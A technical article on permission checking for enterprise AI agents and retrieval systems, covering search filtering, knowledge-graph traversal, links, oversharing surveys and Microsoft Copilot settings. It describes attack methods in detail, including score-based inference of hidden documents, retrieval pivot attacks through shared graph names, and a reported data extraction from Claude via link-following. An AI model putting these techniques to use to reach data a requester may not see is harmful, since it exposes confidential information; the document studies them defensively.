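| Method | How it works | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then check | Search everything, then ask OpenFGA about each result | The search returns few results, or the user may read most of the collection |
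| List, then search | Ask OpenFGA for everything the user may read, then search only that | The user may read about 1,000 documents or fewer, a small share of the total |
| Local copy, search, then check | Keep a local copy of permissions up to date, filter with it, then check the remaining results live | The user may read many documents, but still a small share of the total |

Ana's 500 chunks suit the "list, then search" method. For a larger scope, the local copy does most of the filtering, and the live check at the end examines only a few documents. That check can remove a document Ana has lost access to, but it cannot add one that the outdated copy wrongly excluded.

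A permission check is only as current as the data it uses. When documents come from an outside service such as SharePoint, OpenFGA holds a copy of their permissions, which the company must keep synchronised. Checking the live permissions requires querying SharePoint directly.

Even a live check does not help if the indexed text is out of date. Carl would pass the check after Ben gave him access, but the index might still contain the paragraph that Ben had deleted. To avoid this, the agent can use the index only to find documents, then open the current versions with the requester's token. For five documents, the extra calls are usually manageable. The agent also needs to use the requester's token for any document it reaches through a link after the search.

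### What a filtered search can reveal

A search can reveal something about forbidden documents without returning their text, most simply through the number of results. If a page reports 12 matches but shows Ana only five, she knows seven are hidden. With post-filtering, leaving out the total is not enough, because if Ana requests five results and gets two, she can tell that the filter removed three. She could search for "dissolve the database team" and "enlarge the database team" and compare how many results disappear. Pre-filtering prevents this leak because forbidden chunks never take up places in the results.

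Rankings can reveal more. Büttcher and Clarke built two search systems for multi-user computers and showed that the one that filtered results after the search let any user obtain information about the content of files they had no permission to read.

Keyword search makes this possible because it usually gives rare words more weight. A common formula for the weight of a word t is:

weight(t) = ln(N / nₜ)

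Here N is the number of documents in the index and nₜ is the number that contain the word. Suppose the index holds 50,000 documents and Ana creates one containing the word "redundancies". If no other document contains it, its weight is ln(50,000) = 10.8. If three hidden documents also contain it, the weight is ln(50,000 / 4) = 9.4. If the search shows scores, Ana could use her own document's score to tell which case is true. If it shows only the order of results, she could create other documents containing an invented word, vary how many there are, and see when they rank above the first one.

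Büttcher and Clarke's other system did not have this problem. In *Multi-User File System Search*, Buettcher (2007) likewise builds the permission rules into the search instead of applying them afterwards. To close the leak, a system has to calculate word statistics only from documents the user may read. A purely vector-based search avoids this leak because cosine similarity does not use such statistics, but systems that combine it with keyword search still have the leak.

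Search time may also reveal that forbidden chunks exist, because a search that continues until it has five permitted results takes longer when many forbidden chunks are close to the question. A difference of a few milliseconds would be hard to notice through an agent, since the model takes seconds to answer, but easier to measure with direct access to the search tool. The zero leakage that Arceo and Narsing report does not cover this risk, because their security guarantee excludes timing and cache attacks. An index that contains only chunks the user may read removes the risk, because forbidden chunks then don't affect the search path.

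## Leakage through links and knowledge graphs

Even when a filtered search returns only documents Ana may read, the agent can follow links from those documents to one she may not. Suppose her search returns the launch plan, which links to the incident report, which links to the reorganisation memo. If only the search index checks permissions, the two linked documents go unchecked. An agent with a service account can then open both, and the memo enters its context.

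A link shows that somebody thought one document relevant to another, but software can easily and wrongly treat it as permission for readers of the first document to read the second. *ObjectGraph* (2026), a proposed file format for agents, lets authors mark one entry as requiring another. When an agent looks up how to deploy a program, the software automatically fetches the required entries too, for example one on access keys. The format gives each entry a role and hides the contents and existence of entries meant for other roles. This works only if a trusted program reads the file for the agent, because anyone with the whole file can read every entry.

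### A name that two documents share

A search can also use a knowledge graph to get from one document to another when neither links to the other. A knowledge graph represents things as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. To build one from documents, a program finds the names of people, systems and companies in each chunk and creates a node for each name. It then connects each chunk to the names in it with edges, often labelled MENTIONS.

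Suppose someone deletes the link from the incident report to the memo, but both documents name the faulty database, "orders-db". The graph still contains this path:

incident report → orders-db → reorganisation memo

The two documents have ACLs, but the name that links them usually doesn't, because it appears in documents with different readers. A search that checks permission only at its starting point can therefore follow the name to the memo.

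The same kind of path also makes these graphs useful. According to *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (2026), relevant evidence often lies two or three hops (steps along an edge) from where a search starts.

### The retrieval pivot study

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this kind of search brings back forbidden material. The system combined vector search with a knowledge graph:

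1. A vector search returned the ten chunks most similar to the question, considering only chunks the user was allowed to read.
2. The software found the graph nodes for those chunks.
3. It followed edges outwards from them, nearest nodes first, for up to two hops and 100 nodes.
4. It put the original chunks and the new nodes into the model's context.

The main measure, Retrieval Pivot Risk, is the probability that a question brings at least one unauthorised item into the context:

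RPR(u) = Pr[some item x has tenant(x) ≠ tenant(u) or sensitivity(x) > clearance(u)]

Here u is the user, and each document has one of four sensitivity levels, from public to restricted.

Thornton used three collections. The first had 1,000 synthetic documents from four tenants: engineering, finance, human resources and security. The second had 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with five departments as tenants. The third had 887 sections from annual reports that 20 companies filed with the US financial regulator, with four industries as tenants.

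| Collection | Questions with a leak | Leaked items per question | Items in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 334 of 350 (95%) | 16.0 | 110 |
| Enron emails | 139 of 200 (70%) | 7.1 | 45 |
| Company filings | 17 of 200 (9%) | 0.4 | 39 |

Vector search alone leaked nothing in any collection. Thornton also gives an "amplification factor" of 160 to 194 for the synthetic documents, but this figure means little because it is the leakage divided by that of vector search. Vector search's leakage was zero, so Thornton had to substitute an arbitrary small number.

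The 350 questions about the synthetic documents were ordinary requests, such as one for a summary of a supplier's contract, and nobody had planted anything in the collection. Seven kinds of attack also worked against the unprotected system, but none got past the permission check Thornton then added.

Removing a few sensitive names from the graph would not have solved the problem. Of the 334 leaks, 175 did not pass through any name Thornton had deliberately shared between tenants. Dates, sums of money and generic terms also connected unrelated documents. In a separate test with no deliberately shared names, 93 of 100 adversarial questions still caused leaks. Adding 40 such names raised the average number of leaked items from 21.5 to 34.5 but hardly changed the share of questions that caused leaks. This casts some doubt on Thornton's explanation that the real collections leaked less often because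 their tenants had fewer names in common.

The percentages probably overstate the harm. An item from another tenant counted as a leak even if its label was "public", and 92% of the Enron emails had that label. In the synthetic collection, the user was always an engineer, but the questions covered all four departments. Thornton describes half of the Enron questions as adversarial in one passage and all of them as benign in another, so the 70% may not apply to ordinary questions.

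All the leaks occurred exactly two hops from the starting chunk, but the design made any other result unlikely. The first hop led to names, which did not count as leaks, and the search stopped after the second. Graphs that connect names directly to other names could leak at greater distances.

Leaked information in the context does not always reach the answer. Thornton gave several language models contexts containing leaked names and measured the rate at which those names appeared in their answers. The rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the model and the collection.

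### Checking permission at every hop

Thornton's main remedy is per-hop authorisation, which applies the permission rule again to every node v that the search reaches:

permitted(u, v) = (tenant(v) = tenant(u)) and (sensitivity(v) ≤ clearance(u))

In Ana's company, the rule would use ACLs instead of tenants and levels, so it would check may_read(Ana, d) for each document d. The incident report would pass and the memo would fail, whether the search reached the memo through a link or through "orders-db".

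With this check, no question in any of the three collections caused a leak. The median search took 26.5 milliseconds with the check and 26.7 without it, so there was no noticeable delay.

The lack of leaks is unsurprising, since the check removes exactly the items that the risk measure counts. It confirms that the code worked, but the study is more useful for showing how much leaks without a check and how little time the check adds. The check was fast partly because the graph stored each document's labels. These labels can be out of date, like the permissions copied into a search index.

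Wrong labels would also defeat the check. Thornton changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels at random without causing a leak, but left the tenant labels correct. If a finance document carried the engineering label, any engineer with sufficient clearance could receive it. Thornton therefore recommends that the system assign labels instead of accepting them from uploaders.

### Shared names and the finer design

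The check also removes every shared name from the context, because names have no tenant and so never match the user's tenant. In the synthetic collection, the average context shrank from 110 items to 56. Of the 54 items lost, 16 were leaks, and the study counts the other 38 as authorised.

Thornton accepts the objection that this amounts to switching off movement through shared names. But the tested software explored the graph without restriction and then filtered the results, so it kept engineering chunks it had reached through a shared name. If it had stopped at each node that failed the check, it would have stopped at the shared names and found little beyond the original ten chunks.

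Thornton proposes a finer design that treats passing through a node separately from showing it:

- Each name has a list of the tenants whose documents mention it.
- The search may pass through a name, and show it, if the user's tenant is on the list.
- The search checks the tenant and sensitivity of every chunk it reaches.

Ana's search could then pass through "orders-db", because she is allowed to read the incident report that mentions it. It would find her own department's notes on the database and reject the memo. Thornton has not built or tested this design. The lists would need updating whenever someone added or deleted a document.

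Another leak is possible in this design because Thornton's software describes each name to the model by its type and three of its relationships. If one of the relationships for "orders-db" came from the memo, Ana could learn that the database's repair team was part of a reorganisation without seeing any of the memo's text. The risk measure wouldn't count this leak because it excludes names without a tenant.

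Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that such relationships are easy to extract. They built graphs from Enron emails and medical conversations and asked the systems to list all retrieved names and relationships with their full descriptions. The graph systems revealed less of the original text than ordinary retrieval did, but more names and relationships. To prevent this, a graph could record which documents each relationship came from and show Ana only the relationships supported by a document she may read. Some systems also write summaries of whole regions of a graph in advance, and these need similar treatment.

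### Limits on the type and number of links

An edge-type allowlist restricts which relationships a search may follow. In Thornton's example, general questions may use MENTIONS, DEPENDS_ON and BELONGS_TO edges, but not the vaguer RELATED_TO. Thornton tested the allowlist only together with the per-hop check, which had already removed every leak, so the experiment does not show whether the allowlist adds any protection. The allowlist alone would not stop the main problem, because the path from the incident report through "orders-db" to the memo uses only MENTIONS edges.

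Allowlists can still stop a search from reaching relationships that are sensitive in themselves, such as who reports to whom. *Read privileges*, from the documentation for the graph database Neo4j, explains that administrators can grant or deny access by type of relationship. Granting only what people need is safer than granting everything and listing exceptions. Neo4j's *Limitations* gives the example of a role that may read every employee's salary except that of anyone whose position is "CEO". If the chief executive's record has no position, the exception does not apply and the role can read the salary.

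An allowlist also has to cover queries that do not name a relationship type. *Dynamic Authorization for Knowledge-Base Agents in 6G* (2026) proposes a system for telephone networks that checks each relationship type in an agent's query. The system refuses queries that leave the type open, because the agent may be trying to crawl the whole database. Agents with a specific administrative role are exempt.

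A traversal budget limits how far a search may go or how many nodes it may collect. Thornton tried 27 combinations of limits without a permission check, using 100 adversarial questions for each:

| Limit | Questions with a leak |
|---|---|
| One hop, any number of nodes | 0% |
| At most 25 nodes | 0% |
| At most 50 nodes, two or three hops | About 66% |
| At most 100 nodes, two or three hops | About 93% |

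The limit of 25 nodes worked because the search filled its quota with nearby nodes before it reached another tenant's documents. In a graph with fewer names per chunk, the search might reach those documents within the same limit. The one-hop limit is more dependable in a graph of this shape, but it stops at the names and never reaches another document. If documents link directly to one another, one hop can lead from the incident report to the memo.

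Many systems have such limits for other reasons. *LiteRAG* (2026), which aims to make graph retrieval more efficient, stops at a maximum depth, at a maximum number of nodes for each starting point, or when no neighbouring node is relevant enough. None of these rules depends on who is asking. A budget is still worth having alongside a permission check. In Thornton's tests, adding a budget reduced the average context from about 57 permitted items to 29, which gives the model less irrelevant text to read and limits the damage if a label is wrong.

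### Filtering afterwards or stopping at forbidden documents

Thornton's software followed edges through forbidden documents and removed those documents at the end. Thornton chose this method because it was simpler to build. Thornton considers it as secure as stopping at a forbidden document, but did not test that alternative.

The two methods differ when a forbidden document links to a permitted one. Suppose the memo links to a hiring plan that Ana may read. If the search passes through the memo and removes it afterwards, the hiring plan remains in the context. Ana then asks about launch delays and gets an answer about hiring. Nothing she can read connects the two, so she may well conclude that a hidden document does. If the search stops at the memo, it never reaches the hiring plan by that route. Both methods would score zero on Thornton's measure because Ana is permitted to read the hiring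 plan.

As in a search index, hidden documents can also affect the number and order of Ana's results. *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* describes HippoRAG, which spreads scores from the starting nodes along the graph's edges. A permitted document could then rank highly only because the memo links to it, and removing the memo after scoring would not change that rank.

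A stricter rule avoids all of these problems by requiring the search to return what it would have returned if the forbidden documents had never been in the graph. The search can do this by following only links and names that come from documents the requester may read, and by applying its limits and calculating its rankings on that part of the graph alone.

Hiding sensitive nodes may make permitted documents unreachable. Blaustein, Chapman and colleagues (2011) show in *Surrogate Parenthood* that hiding a few nodes can cut off most of a path. They measured "path utility", the share of other nodes to which each node remains connected, averaged over all nodes in the original graph, with hidden nodes counting as zero. In their example, an 11-node social network from a criminal investigation, hiding the five sensitive nodes reduced path utility from 1 to 0.13.

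Their remedy lets the information's owner mark each connection as "visible", "hide" or "surrogate". A surrogate connection may join two permitted nodes without showing what lies between them. In the example, investigators could learn that two people are connected but not that the connection runs through a gang. One surrogate connection raised path utility to 0.27. Replacing the gang's node with a less detailed version, while keeping its connections visible, raised path utility to 0.38.

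Neo4j's patent *Correctness-preserving security for graph databases* makes a similar distinction between reading a node and passing through it. In its example, a clinic's receptionist may follow the path from a patient through a diagnosis to a doctor, but may not read the diagnosis. The patent reveals that connection intentionally, because the receptionist needs to know which doctor is treating which patient. The same setting applied to the memo would reveal a connection that Ben wants to hide. A search should therefore stop at forbidden documents unless the owner has decided that the connection itself may be known.

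Stopping does not hide everything either. Blaustein and colleagues point out that someone who knows how complete the original graph was may suspect missing links where the visible part is split into separate pieces. In Ana's case the clue is plainer, because the incident report contains a link she cannot open. If the text of that link is "Plan to dissolve the database team", she learns the secret from the report itself, and a check on the memo cannot prevent that.

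### Hyperlinks, attachments and threads

There is less evidence on agents that choose which links to follow. Thornton's software followed every edge within its limits, whereas an agent might open fewer documents but follow a promising trail further. The study's leak rates therefore do not apply to such agents. *Building Trustworthy Graph-Agentic RAG for Social Good* (2026), a survey, concludes that the best-known studies of graph retrieval show that it can be useful but do not show that it is safe with outdated access policies or sensitive data. Xu and colleagues also call for more security tests of agents, including tests of whether planted material affects later sessions.

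Each fetch needs its own permission check, however the agent finds the document. For an ordinary hyperlink, the agent's software should request the page with Ana's token for that service. If the service refuses, the software must not try again with a service account. It should also apply the check to the link's final address, since a link can redirect to another site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one reason why a list of trusted sites is not enough. OpenAI's safeguard checks whether the exact address is already public. This is meant to stop private data from leaving inside a web address, so it does not replace a check on what Ana may read.

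An agent that is restricted in which pages it can fetch first can still leak data by following links on those pages. Willison (2026) describes how a researcher extracted private data this way from Claude, whose fetching tool accepted only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or an already fetched page had linked to.

An email attachment can be a copy of a file or a link to a shared file. Everyone who receives the email gets the copy. A link looks much the same in many mail programs, but the shared file has its own ACL, which may exclude some of the recipients. For a link, the agent should check that the file's ACL gives Ana access, even though she is allowed to read the email.

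An email thread can also link to messages that the requester never received. Suppose Ben adds Ana to a thread at the tenth message. She is allowed to read any earlier messages quoted in her copy, but an agent with access to every mailbox could use the thread's identifier to fetch the full conversation, including replies that never reached her. Requesting the thread from Ana's own mailbox with her token avoids this. Chat systems need a similar check if people who join a conversation late cannot see its history.

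### Links that grant access to anyone

A "capability URL" opens a document for anyone who has the address, without signing in, much as Hardy's tickets work for whoever holds them. Tennison, in *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, notes that such links are easy to pass on but can leak in many ways because people and programs don't generally keep web addresses secret. Mendelsohn (2014), in *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, goes further and calls it a mistake to encourage their use, because the web was not designed to preserve this kind of secrecy.

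A requester-scoped token does not protect a document shared with "anyone with the link", because the document opens for anyone who has the address. Suppose the memo contains such a link to a list of redundancies. Ana cannot open the list because she has never seen the address. An agent that took the address from the memo, or from an index built with a service account, would give her access she does not have. The agent's software should check where it found the address and follow the link only if Ana supplied it or it appears in something she may read.

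Company-wide links are a middle case, since they work for any employee who has the address. According to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), creating one does not make the file appear in search results or make it available to Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Each person has to "redeem" the link first, after which SharePoint recognises their access. An agent that opened every such link with Ana's token might redeem them on her behalf, and the files could then appear in her later searches. It would be safer to show her the link and let her decide whether to open it.

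The agent can also leak access by citing its sources. Suppose the incident report contains an "anyone with the link" URL for the database's error log. Ana is allowed to read the report, so the agent may open the log for her. If it then posts the URL in the shared channel, Carl can open the log too, although he cannot open the report.

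## Global search, overshared files and allowlists of sources

Checking Ana's permissions on every search result and every link still lets the salary table through, because its ACL admits all employees.

The mistake may have done no harm for years, because nobody outside human resources had a reason to open that folder. A global search removes this protection because it covers everything the requester may read. If employees ask the agent 400 questions a day, and one question in 2,000 is close enough to the table's notes column to retrieve a chunk of it, somebody will see part of the table about once every five days without looking for it.

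Security specialists call a file "overshared" when more people can open it than its owner intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article in Fortune, explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but many can view far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed in years. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems assumed that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans", whereas agents do not get tired.

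Bargury also reports many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He gives no number, and his company, Zenity, sells security for AI agents. The leaked layoff plan in the article's title comes from a comedy sketch.

### How common oversharing is

Most of the figures come from companies that sell software for managing Microsoft 365. Their publications include Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026), CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) and ShareGate's *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* (2026). Poireault's *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (2026) describes the Syskit report in more detail.

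| Survey | Respondents | Permission reviews | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syskit | 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK | 43% completed a thorough review before deploying AI tools | 39% confirmed an incident in the past two years linked to wrong settings or excessive access |
| CoreView | 279 IT and security decision-makers, 86% of them in the US | 63% postpone or limit access reviews because they take too long | 66% delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing SharePoint data |
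| ShareGate | More than 850 IT and security leaders in the US, Canada and Europe | 51% completed an organisation-wide review since enabling Microsoft's AI | 29% said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data they should not have accessed |

In the article's summary, Poireault applies the 43% to organisations with AI agents, but in the text, to all respondents. A third of Syskit's respondents said they had files shared with "Everyone", and 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff.

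Syskit also found that 91% of respondents were confident that AI would show users only what they are authorised to see, while 58% admitted that departments could open confidential content they should not see. Both can be true, though Syskit presents them as a contradiction. If the agent shows Ana the salary table, it shows her something she should not see but that the system authorises her to open.

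For samples of this size, chance alone would move the main Syskit and CoreView percentages by five or six points. The bigger problem is that respondents may not know the answers. Only 4% of Syskit's respondents could produce a complete access report within an hour, and 55% would need a day or more. CoreView's 66% measures worry rather than leaks, and its press release also promotes the company's SharePoint product. ShareGate's 29% is closer to the figure we want, but it depends on what managers remember and were willing to report.

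Independent researchers have measured related problems. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 8,000 third-party applications for Microsoft 365 and found that they commonly request more access than they need. In a user study reported in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants gave agents too much access much more often than too little. Neither project counted overshared files, so the true rate is still uncertain. A company can make a rough check of its own oversharing by creating an account with an ordinary employee's access and using it to ask the agent about salaries, redundancies and disciplinary cases.

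### Leaks that reveal a document exists

A company might label the salary table "confidential" and configure Copilot not to process files with that label. According to Microsoft, Copilot then does not read the file or use it in the answer, but the file can still appear in the answer's citations. Ana would see its title, and because her permissions haven't changed, she could open the file and read the salaries.

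An assistant's refusal to disclose a file can also leak information. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the author sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose it. The author already knew about the email, but the same reply about someone else's document would confirm that the project existed.

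Customers reported from 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails despite the label rule. Microsoft traced this to a coding error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The emails were in the users' own folders, so the error did not by itself show them to anyone new.

Search results can reveal documents that the requester cannot open. *Domain Search security*, HCL Software's documentation for its Domino server, warns that searches of ordinary file systems list files whether or not the user may read them, and that people may learn something confidential just from seeing a result. It advises administrators to index such a file system only if its security is not a high priority.

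Error messages can also reveal that a file exists. If the agent answers "you do not have access" when Ana asks for the reorganisation memo, but "not found" when she asks for a memo she has made up, she can learn which memos exist by guessing. The document store should therefore give the same reply in both cases, and the search tool should check permission before it returns a title, a snippet or a count.

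That leaves the requester unaware that an answer may be incomplete. A general notice can help if everyone sees it whatever they ask, because it then reveals nothing about a particular document. Microsoft used such a notice with Restricted SharePoint Search, a setting that limits which sites Copilot can search. Users saw a message that an administrator had restricted Copilot's sources, which limited its answers.

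A search that hides every forbidden title can still leak information through its scores, as Büttcher and Clarke showed. In the version of this attack in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026), the attacker adds two otherwise similar documents, one containing the word of interest and the other a random string that should appear nowhere else. If the word scores lower than the string, a hidden document also contains the word.

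### Private facts in outgoing queries

If the agent also searches the web, its queries leave the company. Ana is allowed to read the incident report, so the agent can use it to look for a fix for the database fault. If its query includes the fault, the product's name and the launch month, the search provider learns that the launch is in trouble. Checking Ana's permissions does not prevent this, because she is allowed to read the report even though the provider is not.

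In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an observer can learn from such queries alone. They built 1,001 chains of questions in which each answer is needed for the next question. Most chains alternate between a company's private documents and public web pages. In one example, an agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a shop, Lee's Market. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document, then searches the web for something else involving 15%. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest how fast the shop's traffic grew.

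Gurung and colleagues used a second model as the observer. They gave it the web queries in order, but not the documents or the agent's answers, and had it state private facts or answer questions about them. They counted a leak if at least one attempt was fully or partly right. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct leaked in 34.0% of chains. Adding a prompt about the risk lowered this to 25.5%, mainly because the model searched the web less. The prompt's effect varied widely among the six models they tested.

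They then trained the model with a penalty for revealing queries. A classifier estimated the probability P that a set of queries leaked something. For each new batch of queries w, and the recent queries W including that batch, the costs were:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The penalty was the larger of two terms, direct and mosaic. Suppose a batch of queries has a leak probability of 0.3, the earlier queries have a leak probability of 0.4, and the combined probability is 0.8. The direct term is zero but the mosaic term is 0.3, so the model learns to avoid a query that is revealing only in combination with others.

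| Version of the model | Chains answered fully | Chains with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to answer well | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained with the privacy penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Privacy penalty, with all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training only for good answers made the leaks worse, partly because the model sent more queries. When trained with the penalty, the model still searched more than the original model, but it named the company in 16.8% of queries instead of 42.9%.

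The measured leak rate depends on the observer model. On a sample of 100 chains, a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks in 14.3% of the penalised model's chains, compared with 7.3% for the observer used in training. The test was also designed in a way that made leaks likely, because the chains required agents to combine private and public facts and the observer saw every query. It used synthetic documents from only three companies, and the trained models had at most 7 billion parameters.

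A company that cannot retrain its model could rewrite requests before they reach the outside search. In *Need to Know* (2026), a separate model rewrites the request to leave out private details the search does not need, and trusted software later combines the results with the original question. Rewriting cannot hide details the search depends on, such as the name of a competitor the company is thinking of buying.

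Microsoft uses almost the same case to explain Copilot's web searches. When a user mentions a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam, Copilot searches Bing for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Copilot leaves the acquisition out of the queries, and Microsoft removes the user's and the organisation's identifiers. A query may still draw on a document the user has open or refers to, and Microsoft's usual data protection agreement for business customers does not cover these queries.

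Administrators can turn web search off for work data and leave it on for general questions. A newer rule, still in preview, blocks web search when a prompt contains sensitive data such as a passport number. Microsoft notes that the rule checks only what the user types, not uploaded files. The rule probably wouldn't catch a prompt about an acquisition unless the company had defined a pattern for it.

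### Choosing sources for a channel or project

An allowlist of sources limits the agent's search to places that someone has chosen. For a requester r in a channel or project p, the agent may search:

searchable(r, p) = readable(r) ∩ sources(p)

The list for the launch channel might contain the launch folder and the incident tracker. Ana's agent would then find the launch plan and the incident report but not the salary table, because the human resources folder is not on the list. The agent cannot search a new site until somebody adds it to the list.

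The agent searches only what is both on the allowlist and readable by the requester, so a wrong entry cannot give Ana access to anything new. At worst, it lets the agent find files in one more source that were already shared with her by mistake. The list doesn't protect against sharing mistakes inside an approved source. If someone saves a copy of the salary table in the launch folder, the agent can find it there.

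The agent's software should use the channel's identity to look up the list, never text that the model or a document supplies. It should also apply the list when the agent follows a link. This list governs what the agent reads, and a company needs a separate list of places where the agent may send data.

The channel's owner is probably the best person to maintain the list, because they know which folders the project uses. An administrator can approve additions and set them to expire when the project ends. Requests made outside a channel, such as in a private message, need a default list, which might include only the staff handbook and similar material.

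Few companies seem to rely on such lists. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey in which 1,100 IT and security decision-makers named their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio explained that it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. Companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Starting with a short list avoids this because users then have a reason to ask for additions.

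### Restricted SharePoint Search and its successors

Microsoft introduced an allowlist for Copilot in 2024. The setting is off by default and the list starts empty, according to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*. An administrator can add up to 100 SharePoint sites, and Copilot and company-wide search then find shared content mainly on those sites, subject to the user's permissions. A hub site, which groups related sites, counts as one entry and covers all its associated sites.

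Microsoft's example closely resembles the salary table. Alex, a marketing specialist, asks Copilot about budgets and gets information from a budgeting site whose owner never set proper permissions. After the administrator leaves that site off the allowlist, Copilot returns nothing from it when asked the same question.

Alex can still find his own files, files that others have shared directly with him, files he has opened and files from sites he often visits. The last three groups have a combined limit of 2,000 items. Someone who has already opened an overshared file can therefore still find it through Copilot.

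The setting was meant to be temporary. Microsoft's *Curate the allowed list for Restricted SharePoint Search* says it gives administrators time to review permissions. The limit of 100 sites was tight even for small organisations. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Announces Restricted SharePoint Search* (2024) reports more than 400 sites in its author's own small organisation. Berry's analyst note *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* (2026) concludes that the limit and the effect on ordinary search kept the setting from scaling.

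According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), organisations have been unable to turn on the setting since 31 July 2026, and it will stop working after 31 January 2027. Microsoft recommends Restricted Content Discovery instead, which hides individual sites from Copilot and company-wide search.

The replacement reverses the default by letting Copilot search every site unless an administrator has marked it, so forgetting a site leaves it exposed. The mark also takes time to reach the search index. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that this can take more than a week for a site with over 500,000 items. Administrators can let the people who run each site manage its mark, but those people must give a reason for each change.

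Until July 2026, files from a marked site could still appear in Copilot if the user had recently opened them. Microsoft (2026) announced that month that it was closing this gap. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) points out that the change affects only what people can discover, and anyone with permission can still open the files directly.

A third setting, restricted access control, does change who can open a site. The administrator names up to ten groups, and Microsoft says people outside them cannot open anything on the site, even if they had permission or a sharing link. They could still see some of the files in search results until late July, when Microsoft applied the restriction to search and closed another way of learning that a file exists (Microsoft, 2026).

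| Setting | Can Ana's agent find the salary table? | Can Ana open it directly? | What happens to a site nobody has considered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search, human resources site not listed | Not unless she has opened it before | Yes | Mostly hidden from search |
| Restricted Content Discovery, site marked | No | Yes | Searchable |
| Restricted access control, human resources group only | No | No | Keeps its existing permissions |
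| Corrected ACL on the table | No | No | Keeps its existing permissions |

Restricted access control also has gaps. A team's private and shared channels store their files on separate sites, which need their own settings. By default, people can still share files with colleagues outside the named groups, but those colleagues cannot open them.

### Missed documents, upkeep and repairing permissions

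An allowlist is most likely to leave an answer incomplete when the question needs several documents. If each document independently has a 90% chance of being in a listed source, all three documents needed for an answer are available only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Microsoft similarly warns that both of its search restrictions give Copilot less material to work from, so its answers may be incomplete or inaccurate. A company can estimate the loss by running the allowlist for a few weeks without enforcing it and logging which results it would have removed.

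Correcting the ACL has no such drawback, since Ana never needed the salary table. It also protects the table from employees browsing by hand and from every other agent, once search indexes have picked up the change. But a company with hundreds of sites may not know which files are overshared, and only their owners can say who should have access. In Syskit's survey, 47% of respondents named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern.

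An allowlist of a few reviewed sources can protect an agent from its first day, while correcting years of permissions may take months. The company can start by correcting permissions on the sites where a leak would do the most harm, such as those for pay and legal matters, and add other sources to the list as their owners finish checking them. It will probably want to keep an allowlist afterwards, because people will go on sharing files by mistake.

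Companies that used Restricted SharePoint Search without repairing their permissions have until the end of January 2027 to act. Microsoft will not transfer their lists to the new setting, and warns that restricted content may become discoverable if they do nothing. The new setting may also cost more. According to Berry, it requires at least one paid Copilot licence or a separate plan for every SharePoint user, whereas the old setting came with SharePoint.

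## Limiting an agent to what one task needs

An allowlist of sources is the same for every question in a channel, so it cannot keep out a salary table that someone has copied into the launch folder. To exclude the table, the system must also limit the agent to what each question needs.

ACLs record what Ana may read, but nobody keeps a list of what each task needs. A person has to write rules for the task, or software has to infer the need from the agent's plan or the wording of the request. Any of these methods can let the agent use something the task does not need (a false grant) or block something the task does need (a false refusal).

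OAuth scopes are too coarse to limit an agent to what one task needs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent make bank transfers but cannot restrict it to sending $100 to Bob. Structured authorisation details can set that restriction, but every call then needs its own permission, which is close to asking the user to confirm each step.

Four systems take different approaches:

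| System | Who or what chooses the limit | What the limit covers | What a fixed check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | The user | Resources, such as a folder or a calendar day | Compares every call with the user's permissions |
| MiniScope | A solver, working from the agent's plan, with the user's approval | OAuth scopes | Computes the smallest set and checks every call |
| El Helou and colleagues' matcher | A language model | Tools | Limits the token to the tools the model approved |
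| Progent | A language model, with approval for additions | Tools and the values passed to them | Detects additions and checks every call |

### Rules that people write

The most predictable method is to list what each kind of task may use. OpenFGA's *task based authorization* treats the task as a principal with its own permissions. When Ana asks about the launch, the software could create a task that may read only the launch folder and the incident tracker. Each request must then pass a check on Ana's permissions and another on the task's, and neither check uses a model.

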